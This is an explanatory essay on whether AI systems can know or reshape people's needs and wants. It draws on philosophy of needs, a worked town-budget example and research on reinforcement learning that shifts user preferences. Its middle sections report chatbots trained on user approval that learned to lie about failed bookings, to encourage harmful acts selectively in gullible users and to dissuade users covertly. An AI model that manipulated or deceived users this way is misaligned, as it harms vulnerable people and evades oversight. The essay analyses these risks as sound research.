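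McLeod compares needs to medical conditions. A patient reports symptoms, a doctor looks for signs, and one of them draws a conclusion using what people have learned from many other cases. A person who knows what someone needs can also just tell him. Someone may feel that something is missing without knowing what, just as he can't tell from knee pain alone whether to rest the knee, exercise it or have an operation. McLeod still thinks that in everyday cases the speaker is normally a better authority on his own needs than the listener.

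This explains redefinition fairly well. The assistant gives the newcomer another explanation for her low mood, just as the medicine gives the walker another explanation for his thirst. Only the walker's explanation is true, but neither of them can tell that from the feeling itself.

It also follows that an AI system could know what somebody needs without feeling anything. It would have to combine her reports and behaviour with sound generalisations about what happens to people who go without particular things. Companies with many users have plenty of data on reports and behaviour, but sound generalisations are harder to obtain. McLeod takes many of his examples from medicine, and he deliberately leaves out needs that people have only as moral agents. Doctors know what happens to diabetics without insulin, but there is far less evidence about how long one particular shy woman can do without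 friends nearby.

### Why being right about a need is not enough

Even if the AI is right about what people need, liberals also object that letting outsiders decide this invites paternalism. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who can have either a library extension or exercise equipment. They need exercise, while the extra books only serve aims peculiar to scholars. Yet it would be strange to insist on giving them the equipment if they care more about the library. They may agree that they need exercise and still prefer the books without being mistaken, so better knowledge of their needs would not answer Griffin's objection.

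Other critics worry more about power. The historian Michael Ignatieff observes in *The Needs of Strangers* that the only states promising to meet every need have turned out to be totalitarian, according to *A voice for the weak and needy*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

Defenders of needs reply that a government can include people in decisions about their own needs. Gough wants experts to contribute scientific knowledge and the people concerned to contribute their experience, because experts who ignore local knowledge often produce oppressive or absurd results. He would let both sides negotiate over satisfiers, the specific means of meeting needs, but not over the general character of the basic needs.

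Participation is a good answer to open paternalism. If the university builds a gym, the scholars know that they have lost their library, and they can protest. But an AI adviser might manipulate them by first persuading them that their craving for more books is a symptom of overwork, then helping them draft a request for a gym. The university would have consulted everyone without overruling anyone. So participation protects people much less from an AI that shapes the opinions they contribute than from one that decides for them.

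### Things that only seem to meet a need

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef thought that people everywhere share the same nine needs, including subsistence, affection, understanding and freedom, but that cultures differ in their "satisfiers", the ways they try to meet those needs. *Human Scale Development* (Max-Neef, 1991) sorts satisfiers into five classes by their actual effects.

| Class | Effect | Example |
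|---|---|---|
| Violator or destroyer | Fails to meet the need in the long run and stops people meeting others | The arms race, as protection |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives people a false sense that they have met the need | Status symbols, as a source of identity |
| Inhibiting satisfier | Meets one need, often too thoroughly, and makes others harder to meet | An overprotective family |
| Singular satisfier | Meets one need and has no effect on others | A programme that hands out food |
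| Synergic satisfier | Meets one need and helps with others at the same time | Breastfeeding, which provides affection as well as food |

Max-Neef adds that advertising, propaganda or other persuasion usually leads people to rely on pseudo-satisfiers, and that a pseudo-satisfier can eventually make the need impossible to meet.

In false satisfaction, an assistant tells the user that a need has been met, as in "You've already found the company you were missing". A pseudo-satisfier can work without any such statement. If the nightly conversations make the newcomer feel that she has company while she remains isolated in every way that matters to her health, she believes her need is met because of that feeling, and each conversation renews it. This would also be harder to regulate, since nobody could point to a false sentence.

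None of this shows that conversation with an AI is a pseudo-satisfier. The same assistant could fall into several of Max-Neef's classes depending on the user. It might be an inhibiting satisfier for someone who learns a lot from it but stops going out, and a synergic one for someone who practises introducing herself with it before her first evening at the choir. Researchers would have to find out what happens to its users before they could classify it.

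Max-Neef wanted communities to work out their own lists of satisfiers in group discussions, and *Understanding Max-Neef's Model of Human Needs as a Practical Toolkit* (2023) reports that his model was still quite widely used 35 years after it appeared. This method is weaker when regular users of an AI assistant discuss whether it meets their need for affection. They have to rely partly on how they feel after using it, and a pseudo-satisfier can produce that feeling without meeting the need. Other people in the discussion, such as a sister who has noticed fewer phone calls, might be better judges.

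McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi's account of harm in *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (2025) helps to explain what she would have noticed. Roughly, they hold that harming a living thing involves damaging its capacities to meet its needs, either through bodily injury or the conditions around it. After a year of quiet evenings, the newcomer might be content. But if colleagues have stopped inviting her and she has lost the habit of talking to strangers, she would have a harder time finding company if she wanted it again. On this account, that could count as harm even though she doesn't feel harmed.

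### Created needs

Critics of advertising have long accused companies of creating the needs that they then meet. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse called a need false if powerful interests impose it on people and meeting it keeps an unjust society going. He considered most needs to relax, have fun and consume in line with advertisements false, though he accepted that people may enjoy satisfying them. In Human and Watkins's terms, such a need is a want that people mistake for a need.

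Marcuse thought that only individuals could finally say which of their needs were true, but that their answers would not really be their own until they were free of indoctrination. He also denied that any tribunal had the right to decide for them in the meantime, so nobody is left to decide. An AI company that set out to free its users from false needs would be appointing itself as that tribunal. A manipulative assistant could also use Marcuse's theory to tell the newcomer that she only thinks she needs friends because films and advertisements have taught her to.

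The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a more limited argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He used "dependence effect" to mean that producers in rich societies increasingly create the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising and partly through people copying their neighbours. If a factory has created the demand for its product, satisfying that demand is a poor justification for running the factory. Gough says much the same about markets in general, since wants that an institution has shaped cannot be an independent standard for judging it. The argument applies to an AI product whose makers cite its users' satisfaction as proof that people need it.

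Galbraith also thought that wants which salesmen have to create cannot be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. This doesn't work as a general test, because a diabetic urgently needs insulin but has to be told about it.

Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in a 1961 article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He argued that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex from the society around them. If that made those wants unimportant, then literature, music and almost everything else in culture would be unimportant too. He also denied that a producer can determine what people want, since each producer is only one influence among many, and competitors are always trying to draw people to other products.

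Hayek was right that people learn many of their wants from others, so it would be a mistake to call a need false merely because an AI suggested it. People usually acquire a love of choral music from others, for example. An assistant that gives someone that taste has created a want, but it has probably done her a favour.

His point about competing influences depends much more on circumstances. In 1961, an advertiser's poster was one of hundreds that a woman might walk past. An assistant that talks to her every night, remembers what she said and helps her interpret what other people say to her has far fewer competitors. She could switch to another assistant, but that might not help much if companies also compete in a market for users' intentions. Hayek could still rightly point out that her job and her sister influence her too. How much an assistant can change her wants against such competition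 is an empirical question, and none of these three writers had the data to answer it.

### From individuals to groups

No feeling indicates that a town needs a flood barrier the way thirst indicates that a man needs water. Residents learn about the need from engineers, newspapers and each other. McLeod's two sources, inference and the word of other people, are therefore the only ways anyone can learn what a town needs, which gives considerable power to whoever writes the reports.

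Ivan Illich, a priest who became a social critic, thought that professionals had too much power to decide what people need. His essay *Disabling Professions* (1977) contrasts them with shopkeepers, who sell what they have in stock. In his account, doctors, teachers and social workers tell people what they need and then claim the exclusive right to provide it, until people stop trusting their own judgement and forget how to look after themselves and each other. Illich exaggerated, since people with diabetes, for example, do need medical care, but he was right to worry about one party both diagnosing a need and supplying the remedy. An AI assistant is in the same position when it tells a lonely user what she needs and is itself one of the remedies. But AI also gives patients a quick second opinion on what their doctors say, so it could weaken the professions' power over needs as well as gain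 similar power itself.

In *Struggle over Needs* (1989), the political philosopher Nancy Fraser examines how people who agree on a need in general terms still disagree about what it involves. Nearly everyone accepts that homeless people need shelter, but they disagree about whether this means a bed for the night, a permanent home, or also the job and childcare that would let someone keep the home. Fraser distinguishes struggles over whether a need is a public matter, over how to interpret it, and over who should meet it and how.

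Fraser's example is domestic violence in the United States. Feminist activists turned what most people regarded as a private matter into a political one, and opened refuges where women helped each other. They saw the women as needing money, housing and work as much as safety. When local governments began to pay for refuges, professional staff arrived, and the focus moved towards counselling and self-esteem. This change could happen without anyone lying. Fraser thinks some interpretations of needs are better than others, and would judge them by how inclusive and equal the discussion was and whether the result disadvantages some groups. Gough has a related concern that in international development, poor people lose influence over debates about both the universal goals and the local ways of reaching them.

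Open disagreement of this kind is ordinary politics, and a party can use AI to argue for its interpretation without manipulating anyone. The sociologist Steven Lukes was interested in cases where no argument ever starts. His *Power: A Radical View* (1974) describes three ways of exercising power: winning open disputes, keeping issues off the agenda, and shaping what people want so that they never feel aggrieved. It discusses Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, where a single company dominated, did not do so until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the company's reputation for power, although it had hardly campaigned on the issue.

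Lukes's third form of power is close to what Human and Watkins fear for whole societies, but it is very hard to prove. People in Gary may have disliked the smoke but seen no point in complaining, or cared more about their jobs. To show that somebody shaped their wants, a researcher needs to know what they would have wanted otherwise, and a similar town next door is only a rough guide. Researchers could get better evidence about AI's influence by giving similar groups different versions of a system and comparing what they come to want.

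The communication researchers Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Melvin DeFleur proposed in 1976 that the more people depend on a medium to meet their needs, the more it will affect them. They expected dependence to grow when a medium provides information central to people's lives, and during upheavals such as wars, when people are unsure what is going on. Critics say the theory is hard to test and explains long-term effects poorly. If the theory is right, a widely used AI assistant could become very influential even without any knowledge of its users' needs. Researchers would then have to separate the effects of dependence from the effects of such knowledge.

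### A town sets its budget

Suppose a town council has some money left to spend and asks residents what the town needs. It receives 2,409 comments, each about one subject, and uses an AI system to summarise them. In nine of the comments, residents of the same street complain that the tap water has turned brown. The table groups the other 2,400 in two ways.

| Subject | Comments | Grouped by council department | Grouped by what people lack |
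|---|---|---|---|
| Damp housing | 420 | Housing | Decent housing |
| Potholes | 380 | Roads | Sound road surfaces |
| Parking | 340 | Roads | Parking |
| Evening buses | 310 | Public transport | Company |
| Speeding | 260 | Roads | Safe streets |
| Closed day centre | 250 | Older people | Company |
| Youth club | 230 | Young people | Company |
| Library hours | 210 | Libraries | Company |

If the AI groups the comments by department, roads come first with 980, more than twice as many as housing. If it groups them by what people lack, company comes first with 1,000, because many of those who wrote about buses, the day centre, the youth club and the library wanted somewhere to meet people or a way of getting there. It could also put buses and roads together under "transport" and get 1,290. All three summaries have some basis in what residents wrote. (The heading "company" requires more interpretation,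 as some people want the library open so that they can read in peace.)

The result also depends on how the system ranks needs. Counting comments puts parking ahead of the day centre. If the system ranked by Wiggins's criteria (how much harm people would suffer and whether anything else would do), damp housing would very likely come ahead of both. The brown water might come first, but a summary that drops subjects mentioned in fewer than 1% of comments would leave it out. It would also leave out anyone who didn't write in, such as tenants who are afraid of annoying their landlord. Because the council asked its question while setting a budget, residents are unlikely to have mentioned needs that call for a new rule rather than money.

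So far the AI has influenced only the council, but it begins to influence residents when the council publishes the summary under the headline "Our town needs better roads". A man who wrote about the day centre sees that he is one of 250 people under "Older people" and concludes that few residents share his problem. He has no way of knowing that the 310 people who wrote about buses and the 230 who wrote about a youth club may have much the same problem. In the next consultation, the council asks which roads to repair first. He mentions the potholes outside his house, which are a real problem, and the following year's summary correctly reports that even more residents want better roads.

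Whether this is manipulation depends on how the grouping came about. If the AI followed the council's own filing system, as a clerk might have, the result is a mistake or a bias. It would be manipulation if a supplier with an interest in road building had kept whichever grouping made residents ask for roads.

Checking whether the system's conclusions depend on the evidence works fairly well for the newcomer's assistant, but it would not reveal the problem here, because the summary would have changed if more residents had written about housing. The council would have to ask for several groupings of the same comments, publish them side by side, and let residents read the original comments with names removed. It should also have someone read the rare comments, because the AI could be accurate about all the common subjects and still miss the brown water.

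A clerk could produce the same misleading report, so the example does not yet show that knowledge of needs adds anything. That knowledge might matter if residents got their information from personal assistants instead of a published summary. An assistant could tell a mother that better roads mean a safer walk to school, and tell the man who misses the day centre that smoother pavements will help him get out more. Both statements might be true. But residents who receive different accounts have no shared report to argue about, and may not realise that they disagree about what the town is buying.

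No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an AI summary of this kind changes what residents believe their community needs. Researchers could test this fairly simply by randomly assigning residents to read different but accurate summaries of the same real comments, and asking them what the town needs most before they read, immediately afterwards and a month later. Some participants should read a summary written by a council officer, and others should read one tailored using the system's information about their own needs, to test whether using that information makes a summary more influential.

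## Mathematical models of AI that changes what its users want

An AI system can learn to change what people want even if nobody intended it to. Developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more frequent. Suppose a company scores its chatbot by how much people use it. If some replies make users fonder of chatting, those users chat more in the following weeks, so the replies score well and the chatbot produces more of them. This can happen without the chatbot representing anybody's wants or needs, and its developers may never learn which replies had the effect. Scoring the chatbot by users' approval can cause the same problem if people give a thumbs-up to replies that are bad for them.

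Galbraith and Hayek disagreed about how far producers create the wants they satisfy, but neither could calculate when producers would profit from doing so. Mathematical models of reinforcement learning make this kind of calculation possible, at least with very simplified representations of people.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as what a user has just written and what the system has stored about him. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, such as sending a particular reply, and the model gives the probability of each state that could follow. The *reward* is a number that the system receives after each action. Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

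$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count towards the total.

If $R$ represents a person's preferences, the formula treats those preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption by adding $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. Because $\theta$ includes beliefs, the model applies both to an assistant that convinces a lonely woman that she needs quiet and to one that makes her enjoy company less.

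Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing someone if the person's $\theta$ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Changes that would have happened anyway don't count.

### Ten weeks with a chatbot

Suppose a man gives time with friends a weight of 0.7 and chatting with an AI a weight of 0.3. He spends each week on whichever weighs more, so he sees his friends. The AI can send him short messages that, after two weeks, change the weights to 0.2 for friends and 0.8 for chatting, where they stay. The company rewards the AI for every week he spends chatting. Over ten weeks, he spends 8 weeks chatting if the AI sends the messages and 0 if it doesn't, so training favours sending them.

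To see how the ten weeks went for him, we can multiply the weeks he spent on each activity by its weight.

| Weights used to judge all ten weeks | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original (friends 0.7, chatting 0.3) | 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 | 2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.8 |
| New (friends 0.2, chatting 0.8) | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.8 |

The influence reduces his total from 7.0 to 3.8 by his original weights, but raises it from 2.0 to 6.8 by his new ones. He would have refused the plan if someone had described it to him at the start, but in a customer survey in week ten he would say he was glad it happened. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have.

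Judging each week by the weights he has in that week can't settle whether the influence helped him. The total is 7.8 with influence (2 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.8) and 7.0 without, so the influence seems to have helped slightly, but this comparison assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If his new weights were 0.1 and 0.4, he would make exactly the same choices, yet the total with influence would be only 4.6. His choices don't show which scale is right. The reversal in the table doesn't have this problem, because each row uses only one set of weights.

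We could also keep the numbers and change the story, so that the 0.7 stands for gambling and the 0.3 for learning the piano with an AI tutor, whose messages reverse the two in a fortnight. Most people would say the tutor had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. So we cannot tell from his preferences before and after whether the AI harmed him. We also have to consider something else, such as how the AI changed his mind, which most accounts of manipulation consider, or what he needs.

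### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy: those the person used to have, has now, will have later or might have had. They find that every rule either rewards the system for undesirable influence in some cases or makes it too cautious to be much use.

Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that step is roughly equivalent to training a recommender system on clicks over a long period. In the ten-week case, this rule gives a total of 7.8 if the AI influences him and 7.0 if it leaves him alone. Another rule scores every step by his final preferences, which resembles the common practice of training chatbots on ratings people give after reading a reply. Under this rule, the ten-week totals are 6.8 with influence and 7.0 without it. In cases of thirteen weeks or more, the total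 is higher with influence.

Serving only his initial preferences would protect him, by a score of 7.0 to 3.8. But suppose he first opens the app when his weights are already 0.2 and 0.8, perhaps because another company's chatbot changed them. Leaving him alone then scores 8.0, and spending two weeks reviving his interest in his friends scores 3.2, so a system following the same rule would leave him isolated. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an AI serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by keeping him writing long after he has come to hate it.

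Developers can also shorten the horizon. Influencing the man brings no reward in the first two weeks, so an AI that counted only those weeks would have no incentive to do it. However, a short horizon encourages influence that brings immediate reward but does damage later. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but makes people trust the site less over time, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Systems with short horizons are also less capable.

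The most cautious of the eight rules allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could reach. It forbids the AI to draw the man away from his friends, but also to help him back to them, since that would be worse than doing nothing by his new preferences. *Constructive Alignment* criticises this rule because it would often recommend inaction in practice, and proposes that a system should improve people's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is on regret, judged by the preferences the person ends up with. An AI that drew the man away from his friends would easily pass that test, because by then he prefers the chatting. A separate limit on how far the system may shift his preferences would have to protect him, and somebody would have to set that limit.

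### Needs as an independent standard

Another of the eight rules is to judge everything by one privileged reward function, chosen in advance, which could be based on needs. Suppose good evidence showed that the man needs to see friends in at least five weeks out of ten. Without influence he sees them in all ten, and with influence in only two, so the AI has harmed him whatever his weights are and whatever he says in the survey. By the same standard, the piano tutor could be acceptable if the man had been gambling away his rent money. A standard based on needs can therefore distinguish two cases that look identical in terms of preferences.

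The objection is that whoever defines the need can determine the result. If the company that runs the chatbot defines the man's need as "regular supportive conversation", chatting counts towards it and he meets the need in all ten weeks, with or without influence. Setting the threshold at two weeks instead of five has the same effect. The company could make either choice honestly, because theories of need rarely specify how much companionship is enough for a particular person. A system that can revise the definition based on users' answers could make the same change without anyone at the company deciding to.

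An outside body could reduce this problem by fixing the definition and the threshold before training, and by counting meetings with friends instead of asking the man how he feels. Somebody would then have to track whom he meets, which many people would not accept. The standard also seems safer for auditing a system than for training it. As the poet's case shows, pursuing a fixed goal can turn a person against it, and an AI that maximised weeks with friends might nag the man until he dreaded seeing them.

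### A simulated recommender

Two years before the paper on changing reward functions, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this kind of influence in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, a recommender offered a selection of items, the user picked one, and the user's taste moved towards whatever the recommender seemed likely to offer in future. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to please, so that a recommender would gain by moving people towards those tastes.

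They compared a short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. They also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from either their initial tastes or the tastes they would have developed by seeing random items. The table shows each recommender's total engagement score, judged by different tastes.

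| Tastes used to judge engagement | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes, the same reversal as in the ten-week case. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls that reduction slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on engagement.

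A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the unpenalised long-term one served users' initial tastes, scoring it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An audit based on such estimates could therefore understate the harm done by the system that most needed attention.

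These results show that a recommender can learn to shift preferences, but not that real ones do, since the researchers deliberately built a world in which doing so benefited the recommender. People may also resist such shifts. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who consume less of what a platform recommends and can then drift back to their earlier opinions. If the man in the ten-week case returned to his original weights after every two weeks of chatting, the AI would have to start again and would gain 4 weeks of use instead of 8. Resistance of this kind therefore reduces the incentive to shift preferences but doesn't remove it.

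### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied user approval instead of engagement. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

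Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the dangers, because the simulation made users who tried it enjoy themselves and rate later replies more highly. On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions.

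For the therapy setting, the researchers then assumed that only 2% of users would approve of harmful replies. Each user had a short background description, and the descriptions of this 2% contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions contained cues other than gullibility.

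This is fairly good evidence that knowledge about individual users can make manipulation more selective. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its replies, so training on their ratings can only teach it tricks that work on raters in general. Training on users' own ratings lets it learn tricks that work on particular kinds of people, and it could recognize those people from what a memory feature stores about them. But the descriptions were more about character than needs, so the experiment doesn't show that knowledge of needs is especially powerful. The simulated conversations, at one or two exchanges, were also too short to show a lasting change in what anyone wants.

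When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, this result is a bad sign for checking a needs-aware system by reading its explanations, because a manipulative system could give the same explanations as a helpful one.

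The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding standard safety examples, even when these made up 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harm but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than lying and closer to the influence that Human and Watkins fear, because users end up believing they never wanted the ticket much.

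### Later tests on real users

The chatbot in that experiment was small even for 2024 and had no real users. Meta has since trained a chatbot on approval from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million replies from the Meta AI chatbot, a tenth of which users had marked with a heart, and trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They trained a new chatbot with a reward that combined these predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

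The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version that gave them no weight. Hearts are rare, so this was a rise from about 0.10% to 0.128% of replies. The largest gains were in role play, relationship support and companionship, where people are perhaps most likely to have an unmet need for company. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

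The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often, because users tend to send a heart at the end of a conversation. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. A system trained to keep lonely users talking would have done the opposite. Training a chatbot to win approval therefore won't necessarily increase use, or vice versa. Han and colleagues confirmed that training on approval changes a chatbot, but they measured users' reactions and didn't test whether the chatbot made people want AI company more.

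*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to showing an unplanned lasting effect. In a large randomised experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and their engagement stayed different after the campaign ended. It is unclear whether the users' tastes changed or the recommender only detected tastes they already had. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns to find hidden preferences.

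These explanations will be hard to distinguish with the usual methods. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) observes that experiments on real platforms tend to be short and subject to the platform's policies, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Using language models to simulate users only partly solves this problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such simulated users came to rate action and horror films more highly after a recommender had shown them little else for more than 20 pages. Psychologists have found the same effect in people, but this result might only reflect what the models learned from text about people.

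Companies continue to train recommenders on users' behaviour. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose developers replaced a learned reward model with signals from users, partly because a recommender can exploit the model's errors. In an online test, training on those signals increased the time people spent in the app by about 0.3%. According to the report, the signals "directly reflect real user preferences". That claim is open to Galbraith's objection if the recommender has helped to form those preferences.

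### Limits on what a system may adapt

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for adapting chatbots to individuals, because training on average preferences serves minorities badly. Gârbacea accepts that a personalised system could gradually turn its own objectives into its users' preferences, which she calls preference laundering. But she replies that giving everyone the same system is also manipulation, since it pushes people towards the majority's norms. This reply is not very convincing, because although a uniform system may well make people more alike, it can't pick out the 2% of users who will approve of harmful advice and treat only them badly.

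She proposes limiting what a system may adapt. Companies could freely adjust tone, length and level of detail to each user, while factual accuracy and safety would stay the same for everyone. In a middle category, which covers emotionally charged conversations and vulnerable users, she would allow personalisation only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. "What you need is quiet" belongs in this category, but being able to see or delete stored notes would do little to protect the newcomer from it.

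## Studies of what AI can learn about a person and whether it strengthens persuasion

Limiting what an AI system may adapt to matters only if adapting to people makes it better at influencing them. Human and Watkins assume that it does, and that AI can learn what a person needs. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately and have rarely measured needs in either case.

### How software extracts needs from text

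Needs-mining means using software to find needs in large collections of posts, reviews or conversations. Researchers typically collect the text, ask people to label a sample of sentences, train a program on those labels, and test whether it labels other sentences the same way people do.

Some early systems identified needs from individual words. *Forecasting People's Needs in Hurricane Events from Social Network* (2018) describes a program that analysed the grammar of tweets about hurricanes. It kept the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and discarded common words and words such as "hurricane" and "Houston". "I need water" produced "water", while "she got trapped" produced "trapped", which isn't a need but shows that somebody needs help. Every hour, the program listed the 40 most frequent words as the most important needs. *An Empirical Methodology for Detecting and Prioritizing Needs during Crisis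 Events* (2020) reviews work by other crisis researchers, who sorted tweets by whether they expressed a need and matched requests with offers of help.

This approach suits disasters, because people who are thirsty or trapped usually know what they need and say so. Needs are harder to identify in everyday posts. For *Mining Reddit Data to Elicit Students' Requirements During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), researchers and paid online workers labelled 3,118 sentences by whether they expressed a requirement. The best program achieved an F-score of 0.79 out of 1. The F-score accounts for both the sentences a program misses and those it picks wrongly. A program would score 0.79 if, for example, it found 79 of the 100 sentences that expressed a requirement and wrongly picked 21 others.

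The people who label the data often disagree. In *Community Needs and Assets* (2024), they sorted online conversations into those about something a community needs, those about something it has, and everything else. They agreed only moderately, which makes it hard to judge how well any program does the same task.

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made it cheaper to mine text for people's needs because they can often classify text with few or no labelled examples. Companies already use them in market research. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (2025) describes a process in which analysts interview customers or collect what they have written online, then pick out the informative sentences. A specially trained model rewrites each sentence as a need, so "I nearly dropped it in the shower" might become "a grip that holds when wet". The analysts then discard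 duplicates.

### Why finding a stated want is easier

Commercial needs-mining often doesn't distinguish needs from wants. *Automating Customer Needs Analysis* (2024), which compared several language models on posts from the travel site TripAdvisor, counts "both essential requirements and preferences" as needs. A wheelchair user's request for a ramp and another guest's wish for a sea view would both qualify. This is sensible for a hotel that wants to please both guests, but the results don't show which requests reflect actual needs.

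The student and community studies measured accuracy against the judgement of people who had read the same text, and the travel study measured it against example needs that people had extracted by hand. A high score therefore shows that software interprets a post about as well as a human reader does, but not that the reader was right about what the writer needed.

Suppose the newcomer from the earlier examples tells her assistant, "I feel lonely, and I turned down another dinner." Nearly any current system could tell that she wants company. To identify what she needs, it would have to decide whether she should practise being in groups, meet people one at a time, or get treatment for anxiety. A panel of readers voting on the answer would also be guessing.

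A proper test would check the system's judgments against what happens to people afterwards. Researchers could give a system the messages of several hundred people who had recently moved, with their permission, and ask it which of them would benefit more from joining a group than from a few quiet weeks. They would then randomly assign each person to one or the other and see whether the people the system had picked for a group gained the most from joining one. Such a study would be slow and expensive, which may be why researchers prefer labels based on people's opinions.

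### Inferring traits, emotions and psychological needs

Emotions are easier to label than most psychological states. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) uses identifying emotions as its example of a task that takes little inference, in contrast to two tasks based on precise theoretical definitions. But an emotion reveals little about the need behind it. Software could correctly label the newcomer's message as sad without showing whether she lacked friends, sleep or money. Facebook's reported inference of teenagers' emotions would likewise reveal little about their needs.

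Personality research has a better way to check whether an AI is right, because people can answer questionnaires about themselves. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) started with 816 people's answers to a test of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers gave each person's answers to language models, had the models fill in nine other psychological questionnaires as that person, and compared the results with people's real answers. The models closely reproduced the relationships between the questionnaires, with an R² above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

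This figure measures how well the models captured which characteristics tend to go together. A model could reproduce the tendency of anxious people to be lonely and still be wrong about which anxious people are lonely. The paper claims that the models predict individuals' traits precisely, but the 0.88 is not evidence of that. The models also worked from answers to a personality test, which are much tidier than months of chat.

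*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) directly scores how far AI advisers support or frustrate people's psychological needs. It uses self-determination theory, according to which people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read whole conversations between the advisers and people seeking help, and scored each adviser from 1 to 7 on each need. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest for supporting autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for supporting competence.

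But the seven people seeking help were simulated by AI, so nobody could say whether the advice had met a need. The study shows that a company could now score every conversation for "needs met" very cheaply. If it then trained a chatbot to raise that score, it would be training the chatbot to get higher scores from another language model.

There is good evidence that AI can detect what people say they want, some evidence that it can infer their traits, and very little evidence that it can identify needs they haven't stated. But manipulation only requires predicting people's reactions, which companies can measure continuously.

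### Early studies of tailoring

According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, the usual explanation for why tailoring might work is that people find a message more relevant when it matches their personality or motives. Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message. If one argument for a policy were best for everybody, knowing more about each listener would not help.

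In 2024, two groups tested whether messages written by language models are more persuasive when tailored to the reader, and got different results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages influenced people more than untailored ones. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute had a language model write political messages using ten facts about each reader, such as age, race and party, and found no gain from the tailoring.

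### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

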